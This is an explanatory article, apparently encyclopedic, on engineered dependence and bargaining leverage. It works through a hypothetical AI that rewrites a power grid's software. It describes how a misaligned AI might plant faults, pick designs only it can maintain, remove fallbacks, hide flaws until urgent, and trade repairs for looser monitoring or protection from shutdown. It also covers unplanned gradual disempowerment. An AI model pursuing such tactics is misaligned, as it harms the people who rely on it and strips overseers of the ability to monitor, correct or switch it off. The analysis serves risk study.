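# Engineered dependence as a route for AI systems to gain bargaining leverage

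## What dependence and bargaining leverage mean

Engineered dependence is dependence that a supplier creates on purpose, for example by removing the alternatives to its product or by designing the product to need the supplier's repairs. It concerns people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system could use it to gain power over people without seizing anything, simply by becoming the only party able to keep something vital running. Most of the ideas behind this worry predate AI and come from bargaining theory, the economics of markets where customers struggle to change suppliers, and work by sociologists and political scientists on when one side's need gives the other side power.

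A hypothetical case illustrates both terms. A utility has an AI system redesign the control software of a regional power grid. The new software reduces outages and allows a smaller night shift. The engineers who knew the old software retire or find other jobs, and nobody trains successors because there is no work for them. Six years later the grid fails. The fault is deep in code that no person at the utility understands, outside contractors say they would need months to fix it, and the hospitals have diesel for a few days. The AI that wrote the software can repair it by evening. The utility will find it hard to refuse whatever that AI, or the company that owns it, asks for in return.

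### Dependence and the cost of leaving

In ordinary speech, "dependence" can mean that one thing varies with another, as ice-cream sales vary with the weather, or that losing something would do serious harm, as losing insulin would to a diabetic patient. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, traced both meanings through several centuries of writing on trade and politics and found that works on relations between states mostly used the second. The second meaning is also the one that matters in bargaining, so dependence here is the loss one party would suffer if another stopped supplying something, even after switching to the best available replacement. A utility that buys all its cable from one firm barely depends on that firm if ten others sell the same cable.

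*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), a founding paper in the sociology of power, breaks dependence into two parts. A party's dependence rises with how much it cares about a goal that the other side can help or hinder, and falls with how easily it can reach that goal elsewhere, taking into account what it would have to give up to do so. In the grid case, people's alternatives have changed after six years, but they care about electricity exactly as much as before.

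Economists have more detailed terms for those routes. A switching cost is the money, time and risk of moving to another supplier or going back to doing the work oneself. One source of switching costs, according to Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), is a buyer's later need for service and repair that would be costly to get from anyone but the original supplier. Lock-in occurs when switching costs are so high that a user stays with a supplier it would otherwise leave, though Farrell and Klemperer add that it is "seldom absolute". A supplier can exploit lock-in through hold-up, which means demanding new terms after the other side has made investments that are worth little outside the relationship. The utility, for example, has rebuilt its substations and procedures around the new software, and none of that spending has much value with a different system.

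Hold-up can arise from ordinary competition, without a scheme to trap the buyer. Contracts often leave later prices open, and Farrell and Klemperer describe how firms then compete for new customers with low initial prices, expecting to charge them more once they have settled in. A very low price for the grid redesign would therefore be weak evidence of a scheme. A buyer who expects hold-up can ask for compensation in advance, which works well enough in simple models but less well when the later harm is a blackout rather than a higher price.

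The opposite of lock-in is a good fallback, a way to keep a function running without the AI system that normally performs it. For the grid, this might be the old software and people who can run it. The people are harder to keep than the software. A utility can save every file and still lose the fallback when the last engineer who can run the old system retires.

### Why dependence alone is not leverage

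Bargaining leverage is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose more without an agreement. Dependence gives a supplier leverage only if the supplier can withhold what it supplies and wants something the dependent side can give. A region with hydroelectric dams depends heavily on rain, for example, but nobody can withhold the rain to bargain with the region.

Withholding may hurt the one who does it. Baldwin retells a story by Norman Angell, an early writer on economic ties between nations, about two men in a leaky boat far from shore, one rowing and the other bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder, and the bailer points out that the rower would then drown too. An AI whose data center depends on the failed grid is in a similar position to the rower, at least until the data center has its own power supply.

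An AI that performs its tasks and pursues nothing beyond them has no demand to make, although its owner may. We can treat an AI as a bargaining party without settling what goes on inside it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a game-theoretic paper on whether people and AI will continue to need each other, requires only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals and that these goals can differ from the ones their developers intended. The two sides can also bargain without negotiating explicitly, as long as each side's actions change what the other gets. For example, an AI that repaired faults promptly for operators who left it alone, and slowly for operators who restricted it, would already be bargaining.

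Emerson equated the power of A over B with the dependence of B on A. But he defined power as a potential, which shows only when A makes a demand that B would rather refuse. Six years of smooth service from the grid AI would therefore be no measure of how much leverage it had gained.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

A party's disagreement payoff is what it ends up with if bargaining fails. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 a rule for how two sides who can both gain from a deal will divide the gain, and it is still the standard starting point. If the sides can pay each other freely and bargain with equal weight, the rule becomes very simple, as Chen (2008), in *Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, shows: each side gets its own disagreement payoff plus half of what agreement adds. Write V for the total value of an agreement, d_P for the disagreement payoff of people and d_A for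 that of the AI. Then

people get d_P + ½(V − d_P − d_A), which equals ½(V + d_P − d_A).

Suppose a grid that runs with the AI's help is worth 100 in total, and the AI gets 0 if talks fail. While the old engineers are still around, people could run the grid without the AI, and it would be worth 60 to them. An agreement then adds 40, which the two sides split equally, so people end up with 80 and the AI with 20. The other rows of the table change only what happens if talks fail.

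| Situation | People if talks fail | AI if talks fail | Agreement adds | People get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old skills intact | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Old skills lost | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Failure that only the AI can repair | −40 | 0 | 140 | 30 | 70 |
| Old skills lost, but people can impose a cost on the AI | 20 | −40 | 120 | 80 | 20 |

The payoff of −40 is negative because a long blackout also ruins things outside the contract, such as water pumping and cold storage.

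The total is 100 in every row, but the AI's share rises from 20 in the first row to 70 in the third, entirely because people's alternative got worse. Each point that people lose from their disagreement payoff lowers their share of the deal by half a point. The last row gives the same result as the first because only the gap between the two disagreement payoffs matters, and that gap is 60 in both. So people can recover their terms either by rebuilding their fallback or by being able to make a breakdown worse for the AI, say by switching it off or cutting its supply of chips. The second option leaves them just as dependent, and it works only as long as the threat lasts.

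Suppose that 60 is also what the grid was worth to people before the AI arrived. In the first row they have gained 20 from the AI. In the second they have gained nothing, and in the third they accept half of what they once had, because refusing would leave them at −40. Mohseni builds on the distinction between a side's disagreement payoff, which bargaining protects, and what that side had before the two sides met. These amounts can differ, so a deal can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker one worse off than if it had never dealt with the stronger one. The economist Albert Hirschman, whom Baldwin quotes, treated the gain from trade and dependence on trade as two aspects of one thing, so that a country stands to lose what it gained by trading if the trade stops. In the grid case, people gained 20 by starting to use the AI but would lose far more by stopping after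 their skills have gone.

The threat of a terrible outcome gives a party bargaining leverage only if the threat is credible. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a stolen million dollars. Muthoo argues that the bribe will be half a million however harsh the prison sentence, because reporting the thief would earn the policeman nothing, and the thief knows it. By the same reasoning, an AI that threatened to break a working grid, and would gain nothing by breaking it, should not get much for the threat unless it could bind itself to carrying it out.

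When a grid is already down, the supplier doesn't need to threaten a shutdown, because the customer keeps losing as long as the two sides disagree. Muthoo calls what a party gets during the talks its inside option, and what it would get by walking away for good its outside option. Exclusive repair, where only the original supplier can fix a failure in time, is a much stronger position than the ordinary power to quit because the failure has already worsened the customer's inside option.

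The distinction also helps separate good fallbacks from weak ones. Manual operation that supplies some power during the talks directly improves people's terms. If the utility can use a replacement system only by giving up the AI permanently, the replacement helps only if it is worth more than the deal on offer. If that deal gives people 30, a replacement worth 25 changes nothing, while one worth 45 raises what they get to 45.

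The equal split probably overstates what the people in the third row would get. Muthoo shows that the more patient side gets more, and gives the example of the Thatcher government, which had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal to outlast the miners' union. A utility whose hospitals are running on diesel has no such stock, and an AI may lose nothing by waiting. Chen's general version of the rule allows unequal shares. If the AI takes four fifths of what agreement adds, people in the third row end up at −12. They give up more for the repair than the working grid is worth to them, but are still better off than at −40.

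*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) used bargaining theory to show that unequal economic dependence between states does not by itself give the less dependent state political influence over the other. Trading economic resources for political concessions has to leave both sides better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone. On Nash's rule, the AI's position after the blackout is worth 70. If the AI also wants the utility to relax its monitoring, it has to give up some of the 70 in return. They will make that trade if laxer monitoring is worth 15 to the AI and the utility puts its own loss at 5, but not if the utility puts the loss at 25. An AI with leverage would therefore tend to use it to get concessions on whatever people undervalue. Oversight of AI is plausibly one such thing, because a utility that relaxes it may bear only a small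 part of the risk.

### Three questions and four views

People get 30 whether or not anyone intended their disagreement payoff to fall from 60 to −40. The AI may have written obscure code so that nobody else could maintain it, or even planted the fault. Or the code may just have been complicated, and the utility may have wanted to save on salaries. An investigator would look for different evidence in each case, and a remedy for one might do nothing about the other.

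It also matters who holds the leverage. "The AI can repair it by evening" leaves out the company that may have to authorize the repair and will charge for it. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other bargaining party is the people who control it. The owner of an obedient AI collects the 70, but an AI that could refuse its owner's orders might keep some of it, and the owner might then need the AI as badly as the utility does.

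Whether the dependent side can still leave depends on how much time it has. The utility cannot leave within a few days, but it could train a new staff over three years. Emerson listed four ways in which an unequal relation can move back toward balance, and each has a counterpart here. The weaker side can come to want less of what it gets, as when a region uses less power. It can find other sources, such as the new staff. It can give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship. It can also join with others so that the stronger side has nowhere else to turn, as utilities might by negotiating together.

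There are four main answers to these questions. The first is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would create dependence on purpose to bargain for better terms. The second is that dependence grows unplanned, as people hand work to AI through many separate, sensible decisions and their skills lapse. The third is that the leverage belongs to the companies that own the AI, since they decide when to withhold it and receive what users give in return for it. The fourth, which opposes the other three, is that mutual need and competition protect people, because AI depends on what people supply and users can switch to rival suppliers.

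The first three views can all be true at once, because an owner or a misaligned AI could use dependence that nobody planned. The fourth is a separate claim that people's disagreement payoff would not fall so far, or that the AI's would not stay so high.

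## The view that a misaligned AI would create dependence on purpose

People who hold this view argue that whatever an AI is trying to achieve, whether profit for a client or the proof of a theorem, it will usually do better if it keeps running and has more money, computing power and freedom to act. Philosophers and AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same useful means. An AI that a utility depends on too heavily to switch off has made sure that it keeps running, and it is in a good position to ask for resources. It also got there by being useful, which carries much less risk than fighting people for control.

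### Why dependence might pay better than conflict

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) includes a story, labeled fictional and speculative, in which especially savvy AI agents "enmesh themselves in essential functions", such as power grids and financial systems, making it harder for people to deactivate them. Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, also gives a general argument for the idea. AI systems differ from one another, and companies copy the ones that do well, so traits that help a system spread will become common even if no developer wanted them. Hendrycks expects many of these traits to be selfish, since an AI that will break a rule when nobody can catch it has more options than one that never breaks rules. An essay in TIME applied the argument to off switches, predicting that people will select against AIs that are easy to turn off and come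 to depend on the others.

Selection could produce such AIs without any of them having a plan. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, says an AI behaves selfishly when it helps people build smarter AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. An AI could also become hard to remove by accident. So the evolutionary argument gives some reason to expect AIs that are hard to remove, but less reason to expect AIs that try to be.

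Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) doubts even the weaker conclusion, because intelligent planners do the selecting and may not favor selfish traits even in a ruthless market. The essay accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Its argument works best for traits that buyers can see. A utility sees the price and the number of outages in the first year, but may not learn until the sixth whether anyone else can maintain the software.

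For an AI that does aim at dependence, the philosopher Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), offers a way to ask when it would pay. Carlsmith's framework deals mainly with AIs that try to take over the world, but it also covers milder ways of seeking power. It compares the AI's best plan for gaining power with its best plan for carrying on as people intended. The comparison depends on the chance of success (p) and on four judgments by the AI: how much it values what success would bring (A), how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (I), how bad failure would be (F), and how satisfied it is with the ordinary alternative (S). In the simplest version, the AI seeks power if

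p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S.

Suppose an AI has no scruples, so that I is 0, and values ordinary work at 10. An open takeover would be worth 100 if it succeeded and −50 if it failed, because failure means deletion. With a 10% chance of success, its expected value is 10 − 45, or −35. Becoming hard to replace would be worth only 30, but it has a 60% chance of success, and failure would be worth −10 because people would choose a different design. Its expected value is 18 − 4, or 14, which is more than ordinary work is worth. These numbers are invented, and small changes can reverse the result. If the AI valued ordinary work at 15, it would do the ordinary work.

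Carlsmith illustrates the framework with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with 10 million dollars, and would then have to live on the run. Shleifer and Vishny's *Management Entrenchment* (1989), an economic model of how managers make themselves costly to replace, gives the example of a secretary who keeps the files in a way that nobody else can figure out. The secretary gains much less than the hacker would, but also risks much less. Discussions of AI risk often focus on cases like the hacker's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, suggests that an AI could seek bargaining leverage by hacking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information. The utility's AI, by contrast, was given access to the grid by the utility itself.

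In a comment on Carlsmith's post, Matthew Barnett gave the drawbacks of taking power unlawfully or destructively as a reason to worry less about an AI takeover. But if those drawbacks are large, they also make lawful routes to power, such as supplying a utility with good software, more attractive.

The classic argument for AI takeover avoids most of these calculations by assuming an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI could ignore the consequences of failure, and could probably find a route that its scruples allowed. Carlsmith argues that without this assumption, it is much harder to conclude from power's usefulness that an AI will seek it. An AI that needs people to depend on it is presumably not that powerful, so its incentives depend on the details. Mathematical results have not settled the question either. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*,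 Thorstad set out five challenges to theorems offered in support of instrumental convergence.

### From adoption to concession

In the grid case, the threat would unfold in five steps:

1. The AI offers a solution that works, and the utility adopts it because it is better or cheaper than the old one.
2. The fallbacks lapse. Engineers leave, and managers stop paying to keep the old system usable.
3. A crisis arrives, such as a fault that takes down a large part of the grid.
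4. Nobody except the AI can end the crisis before it does great damage.
5. The AI obtains something that people would otherwise have refused, such as looser monitoring.

People create much of this dependence themselves. Hendrycks describes overseers who check an AI's work carefully at first, then stop for efficiency after months or years of finding nothing to correct. Storms and worn equipment can cause a crisis without the AI's involvement. An AI might therefore need to influence events at only one or two points, by choosing one design over another or by not reporting a problem.

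*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) identifies two kinds of story in expert writing about loss of control. In some, an AI that had seemed cooperative suddenly takes over. In others, people cede control gradually as AI replaces them. The engineered dependence scenario combines the two. People gradually come to depend on the AI, and that dependence gives force to its sudden demand.

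All five steps have to happen, however. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have about a 17% chance. If an AI worked for twenty utilities and the cases were independent, it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But they would hardly be independent, since a utility that discovered the scheme could warn the others.

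### Four ways to become hard to replace

A planted fault is a defect that a supplier deliberately puts into a solution so that it fails later. Some human contractors have done this to their clients. A planted fault lets the AI cause the crisis as well as repair it, but it leaves a defect that may be hard to explain innocently. In the calculation above, the plan to become hard to replace was worth 14 because the AI would lose only 10 if it failed. If people who found a planted fault would delete the AI, a loss to it of 50, the same plan would be worth −2, and the AI would do better to work normally.

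An AI could instead build a system that works as promised but is so intricate that only the AI can repair it quickly, even if it hands over full documentation. Engineers often have good reasons for intricate designs, so the AI would be creating dependence on purpose only if it chose the design partly because others could not maintain it.

An AI could quietly remove the utility's alternatives without changing the software. It could recommend that the utility close its old control room, let a rival's contract expire and cut a training program that few people attend. Each step saves money, and a human consultant might well recommend the same. The AI's advice would be manipulative only because it omitted that the steps together leave the utility with no alternative to the AI.

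The AI might instead find a real problem, such as a flaw in the power grid, and not disclose it until it is urgent. It did not create the flaw, and when the grid is about to fail, it may truthfully say that it has a repair ready. But if it had disclosed the flaw a year earlier, other people could have prepared their own repair. Shleifer and Vishny mention a plant manager who hides details of operations from headquarters for much the same reason.

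Shleifer and Vishny also show why a supplier with modest selfish motives would create more dependence than its customer should want. In their model, a manager spends the firm's money on assets that the manager runs better than any likely replacement would. If the assets produce B per unit of a manager's ability, and the incumbent has ability a and the replacement has ability b, the firm would lose (a − b) × B by changing managers. The manager's pay rises with that loss. The purchase price doesn't affect the manager's pay, because the firm has already spent the money by the time the board negotiates.

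Suppose an investment of 100 would bring in 90 under the incumbent manager and 60 under a replacement. The firm loses 10 on the investment, but the gap between its value under the incumbent and under a replacement widens by 30, and a manager who captures half of that gap gains 15. The owners are 25 worse off. A manager who owned shares would bear part of that loss, and Shleifer and Vishny treat the manager's shareholding as the main limit on such investments. In this example, the manager would need to own 60% of the firm before the investment stopped being worthwhile to them.

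An AI owns no shares in the utility, but concern for the utility's interests could have the same effect. With these numbers, an AI that gave the customer's losses half the weight of its own gains would still make the investment. A system could therefore be fairly well disposed toward its customer, and behave well on most tasks, while still preferring designs that make the customer dependent on it. However, the model assumes that the incumbent is better than the replacement at running the assets, so an AI that other systems could match would gain nothing this way.

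Shleifer and Vishny stress that these investments protect the manager when the firm cannot recover the money by selling the assets. Even if the board later realizes that the investment was a mistake, the incumbent is still the best person to run what the firm now owns. Hiring staff gives little protection, because a new manager can dismiss them. By the same reasoning, rebuilt substations would tie a utility to its AI more firmly than a software subscription would.

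### What the AI would need

Carlsmith's general conditions for an AI to seek power concern its ability to plan, its motives and its incentives. They amount to five requirements when applied to dependence.

The AI must care about effects in the world that come after the dependence has formed, which takes six years in the grid case. An AI whose concern for the future halved every year would value a gain of 64 in six years at only 1 today, so it would have little reason to pursue it. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for building AIs that optimize over unlimited time, and thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power worth seeking. But some customers will want help with a company's growth over five years, or with a retirement portfolio. Training might also produce longer horizons by accident, for example if an AI came to understand "harmlessness" as including harm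 in the distant future.

It also needs foresight over months or years. The AI must predict, at least roughly, that the engineers will leave and that managers will not replace them. The AI could plan less by favoring designs that need its help whenever it had a choice and waiting for one of them to matter, but this would produce a pattern across many customers.

Continuity across model versions may be the hardest requirement. The AI's supplier will probably replace the underlying model several times in six years, so the model that made the design may no longer be running when the grid fails. The plan then works only if the later model shares the earlier one's goals or has some reason to keep a bargain with it. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that misalignment would be correlated across generations of AIs and across AIs trained by similar methods. It is less clear that an AI would want power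 for its successor, because even copies of one model might each want power only for themselves. A successor with different goals would threaten the plan, since it might understand the old design well enough to repair the grid on ordinary terms.

How much the AI has to hide depends on the method. A planted fault has to stay hidden until it causes a failure, while developers can freely inspect an intricate design as long as the AI hides its reason for choosing it. In every case the AI has to hide its motive for years, including when developers test for such motives.

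Finally, the AI needs to ask for something that people can grant and that will keep its value after the crisis. A utility that loosened its monitoring of the AI to get the power back could tighten it again once the grid was running. The AI would gain more from a concession that people could not easily reverse, such as a copy of itself on computers outside the company's control, but officials would have much more reason to refuse that.

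Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motives, though experiments are a better guide to this than argument. Carlsmith is less sure that the incentives will favor seeking power, even for a superintelligent AI.

### The ceiling on a demand

However badly people need a repair, there is a limit to what they should give for it. Suppose a failure will cost L if nobody fixes it, and people have a probability q of fixing it themselves in time. If they refuse the AI's terms, they expect to lose (1 − q) × L. They may also be able to buy a replacement that is ready in time, at a cost of R. Since they can choose the cheaper way of refusing, they should never pay the AI more than

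the smaller of (1 − q) × L and R.

Say a blackout would cost 10 billion dollars and the utility's own engineers have a 40% chance of ending it in time. Refusing the AI's demand would cost the utility 6 billion on average, so the AI can demand at most 6 billion. If another supplier could restore the power in time for 2 billion, that limit would fall to 2 billion. It would stay at 2 billion even if the blackout would cost 100 billion, because the utility could still pay the other supplier instead.

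An AI that wanted more leverage would therefore gain nothing by making the failure worse while a cheap replacement existed. It would have to remove the replacement, so the quiet removal of alternatives matters more than it seems to. The same rule limits people's leverage over AI. Mohseni proves that only those who control something an AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage over it.

The replacement must be ready in time. If it took effect only after the blackout had done 3 billion in damage, the utility's total cost, and therefore the ceiling, would rise to 5 billion. A replacement that arrived after all the damage was done would not lower the ceiling at all.

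The ceiling is the highest price people should accept, and bargaining would often leave the AI with less. If the two sides split the 6 billion gain equally, an AI with no available replacement would get 3 billion. A replacement would lower that price only if it cost less than 3 billion.

All of this assumes that the people in charge bear the losses and judge them correctly. A manager who expects to lose their job over a long blackout may agree to more than the utility should. If the AI asks for looser monitoring instead of money, the ceiling applies only to what the manager thinks the monitoring is worth.

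### What a threat would cost the AI

The main objection to this view is that making a demand reveals the AI's misalignment. Until then, people have seen a useful system with an unusually intricate design. An AI that withholds a repair until it gets more computing power shows that it has its own goals and will let people suffer for them. Its developer could then retrain it or shut it down everywhere, and other customers would examine what it had built for them.

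An AI would have to weigh the concession it demands against everything it stands to lose. Suppose the concession is worth 2 to it, and its continued operation across all its customers is worth 20. If r is the chance that the demand leads to its removal, making the demand is worthwhile only if (1 − r) × 2 is more than r × 20, so r must be below about 9%. An AI that has been more successful elsewhere would risk more by threatening one utility.

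Research on threats between states suggests a further difficulty. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that coercion works only if the target believes it will be punished for defiance and spared if it complies. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that coercion by strong states succeeds only a third of the time, often because the targets expect to be punished even if they comply. Pauly calls this an assurance dilemma, because whatever makes a threat more credible tends to make the promise to spare a compliant target less credible.

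An AI that had engineered one crisis would be in this position. The utility would have to consider whether paying would end the trouble or lead to another demand next winter. If it saw only an even chance that the AI would make the repair once paid, and the replacement would still be available afterward, the most it would pay in the example would drop from 2 billion to 1 billion. The utility might also agree to everything, get its power back and start training new engineers the same week.

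Defenders of the view can answer that people may be unable to act on what they have learned. The TIME essay argues that once AIs are part of critical systems, disabling them may cause more disruption than people will accept. That could well be true during a blackout, and it might remain so for the years it takes to train new staff. But the AI would spend those years under suspicion, working for people who were trying to get rid of it. An AI with the foresight to engineer dependence should also foresee this, and would have good reason not to make the demand.

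### Leverage without a threat

The more serious reply is that the AI may not need to demand anything. If officials know that removing it would cause months of unreliable power, they may leave it alone without being asked. Political scientists have studied this kind of influence mostly in business. Governments rely on companies to invest, so they avoid policies that might drive investment away and keep some decisions off the agenda entirely, even when no company has complained. Woll (2016) describes how an actor in a privileged position can change other people's choices without visibly pressuring them, because they anticipate its reactions.

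At the utility, this might begin with a proposal to audit the AI's code. The audit would mean running the grid without the AI for a month, so the manager, who remembers the last outage, postpones it until next year. The AI has made no threat that could expose it, and it may not know about the proposal.

This reply explains fairly convincingly how an AI could keep its place, but it does less to explain how the AI would get anything new. *Structural power and bank bailouts* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) quotes the political scientists Hacker and Pierson, who made the same point about business. The fear that companies will stop investing can rule out some policies, they argued, but "this signal cannot tell governments what to do". If the AI stays silent, a manager who is afraid of a blackout can choose to give it more freedom, or to hire engineers and order a second system.

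Culpepper and Reinke argue that companies can also use such a position deliberately, citing the bank rescues of 2008. The American and British governments wanted all their large banks to take part in an industry-wide injection of capital, including healthy banks that did not need it. The American government got its nine largest banks to accept 125 billion dollars. In Britain one large healthy bank refused, and the industry-wide plan failed. American banks had more lobbyists and gave more money to politicians, so that kind of influence cannot explain the difference. Culpepper and Reinke's explanation is that the British bank earned most of its revenue abroad and could risk offending its regulator, while the American banks depended on the American market. In both countries, banks close to collapse had no choice.

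Economic importance alone did not get banks the terms they wanted. All of these banks were very important to their governments, but the one that prevailed had to refuse openly, and it could do so because the government had little power to hurt it afterward. An AI that runs on one company's computers, under one government's laws, is much more like an American bank. It would need somewhere else to run before it could refuse in the same way.

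Unspoken leverage also requires that people know they depend on the AI. If the utility wrongly believes that its own engineers could take over within a week, it has no reason to hold back from an audit. An AI that relies on officials' caution has to let them see the dependence while hiding that it arranged the dependence. An intricate design may allow this, because everyone can see that it is intricate. An undiscovered planted fault, or a problem the AI has not yet disclosed, gives officials no reason to be cautious.

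The AI might try to get around these limits by presenting a demand as technical advice. Hendrycks imagines AIs persuading their overseers that an easily accessible off switch is a needless liability that makes them less reliable. In the grid case, the AI could report that the repair will take ten hours with the monitoring software running and two hours without it. The manager would then know exactly what to concede, without the AI having made a threat. The claim may even be true, but it is specific enough for an engineer or another AI to check, and if it were false, the utility would have evidence of deception. How far the AI could go with such advice would depend on whether the utility still had anyone able to check it.

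## The view that dependence grows without anyone planning it

People who hold this view think ordinary decisions are enough to make a whole society dependent on AI. For example, a utility that doesn't replace a retiring engineer can lose the last person able to check its AI's advice, even if the AI does nothing to cause this.

### What being needed has done for people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. Its title refers to a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human work in the economy, the state and culture. It starts from the observation that economies and governments mostly give people what they need, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because the institutions need them. Firms pay wages because they need workers,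 and in the United States about 60% of national income has gone to labor for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue can give their citizens less attention.

In bargaining terms, being needed keeps the other side's disagreement payoff low. Suppose cooperation between a government and its citizens is worth 100. Without cooperation, citizens would get 20 and the government 0, because it could not collect taxes or staff an army. If the two sides split the gain equally, citizens get 60. Now suppose AI does so much of the work that the government would get 60 without cooperation. Citizens then get 30, although they have lost no skills and the total is still 100. In the grid case, people lost leverage because they came to need the AI more, but they can also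 lose it because others need them less.

Taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income would replace lost wages, but it might not restore citizens' leverage over the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that supports its citizens, instead of depending on their taxes, gains economic leverage over them.

### Why each step makes sense to the person taking it

Companies that keep close human oversight may lose business to companies that let AI decide. AI workers are also easy to copy, while a human expert takes years to train. Kulveit and colleagues add that skills can disappear because people expect AI to make them unnecessary. A student who expects AI to run power grids has little reason to spend five years learning to run one, so a utility could run short of engineers before AI can fully replace them.

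*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how this might feel to those involved. The first companies and politicians to adopt AI do well, and their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI, and the company's share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials find that they don't understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them.

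Oversight may be among the first things firms give up. *Takeover Not Required* is an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of ever more powerful AI. It describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it. The other acts on its AI's recommendations without checking them, so it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Once AI reliably trades better than people do, the second firm earns far more.

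Trading fits this argument unusually well because faster firms make more money and a single mistake loses little. A regional utility often has no competitors, and one unchecked error could black out a city. The pressure on a utility to rely on AI would come mostly from its budget, and would probably be weaker than the pressure on a trading firm.

Even so, utilities that each judge their own interests correctly could all end up worse off. Suppose twenty utilities can lend one another engineers who know the old control software. A team of these engineers costs its utility 3 million dollars a year and reduces every utility's expected blackout losses by 1 million. Whatever the others do, a utility gains 2 million by disbanding its team. But if all twenty do so, each saves 3 million and loses protection worth 20 million. These numbers are invented to illustrate what economists call a public goods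 problem.

### Why unplugging gets harder

At least six properties can make a system hard to switch off. It may gain power too fast for people to react, or without their noticing. It may have backups, so that no single switch stops it. It may have physical, legal, or political defenses. It may spread by copying itself. Other things that people value may also depend on it.

Unlike most other routes to leverage, dependence requires no special abilities from the AI system. It makes a shutdown less attractive to whoever has to decide on it, because switching the system off does damage elsewhere. It also gives the particular people who would be harmed a reason to resist. If the grid AI also kept a steelworks supplied with cheap power, the steelworks' employees and their member of parliament would oppose a shutdown, even if they had never heard of the AI before. People who have become attached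 to an AI companion may resist just as strongly. Those who say "we can always unplug it" leave open who would have to agree to a shutdown and how they would reach agreement.

The MIRI essay explains that the resistance tends to grow because people soon come to regard each improvement as normal. For example, a hospital might use AI to save two hundred lives a week instead of one hundred. If it later proposes to remove the AI, people will think of the hundred patients a week it could have saved, even though they once found the lower number acceptable.

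This kind of dependence doesn't require anyone to lose a skill. Even if the doctors are as good as ever, a hundred more people would die each week if the AI were removed. If the doctors' skills had also lapsed, so that they could save only seventy people a week without the AI, removing it would lead to a hundred and thirty more deaths a week. Training could prevent thirty of those deaths but not the other hundred, because even fully skilled doctors couldn't save those people without the AI.

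The essay supports its argument with a story about the death of Thomas Edison in 1931. According to the essay, the American government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute, until critics protested about lost productivity and danger to life. *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison* (Hoover, 1931) confirms part of this. In it, President Hoover said that someone had suggested turning off the current at generating plants, but that this would be "a great peril to life" because fire protection, water supply and hospitals needed electricity. He asked people to turn off their own lights for one minute instead. The statement does not mention a two-minute cut or a protest about productivity.

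The confirmed part is still a good example of unplanned dependence. Within fifty years of Edison's first power station in New York, the country could not safely go without electricity for a minute. Asking what would happen was enough to deter the president, and nobody had to threaten him. But a tribute is a poor reason to risk lives, and a government facing a serious danger might accept the risk. The essay acknowledges this but argues that people would first have to agree that the danger was real, which would be hard with so much at stake.

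### Leverage that an AI never sought

Some people who worry about an AI takeover think that a misaligned AI is more likely to inherit people's dependence on AI than to scheme for it from the start. They expect people to build much of their economy, and some of their emotional lives, around fairly limited AI systems. A far more capable AI would later emerge within one of these systems and inherit its position. In the grid case, the AI that wrote the control software might have had no aims beyond the job, but a later version with its own goals would be the only one able to maintain that software.

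A later AI that inherited the dependence would avoid much of what made the deliberate plan difficult. It would not need to look six years ahead, share goals with earlier versions or hide its motives while the dependence formed. Developers who tested the original system for bad motives would find none, because it had none. In the earlier calculation, the chance of completing all five steps would rise from 17% to 34% if people were certain to complete the first two themselves, by adopting the system and letting the fallbacks lapse. But the AI would still need something worth demanding, and would still reveal itself by demanding it.

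The AI system would also have to be the only one that could help. The MIRI essay notes that AI is making it cheaper to change suppliers, because it can rebuild old software and convert old data. The essay answers that the major developers are all trying to build a single system that does everything best, and that customers will give the most work to whichever system is ahead. Inherited leverage therefore depends heavily on whether one system gets so far ahead that the others cannot replace it.

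### Two models of unplanned dependence

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who does many similar tasks and delegates some of them to an AI. Write θ for the person's skill, p for the share of tasks delegated and a for the AI's skill, all between 0 and 1. In the main version of the model, skill and delegation change over time as follows:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

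dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

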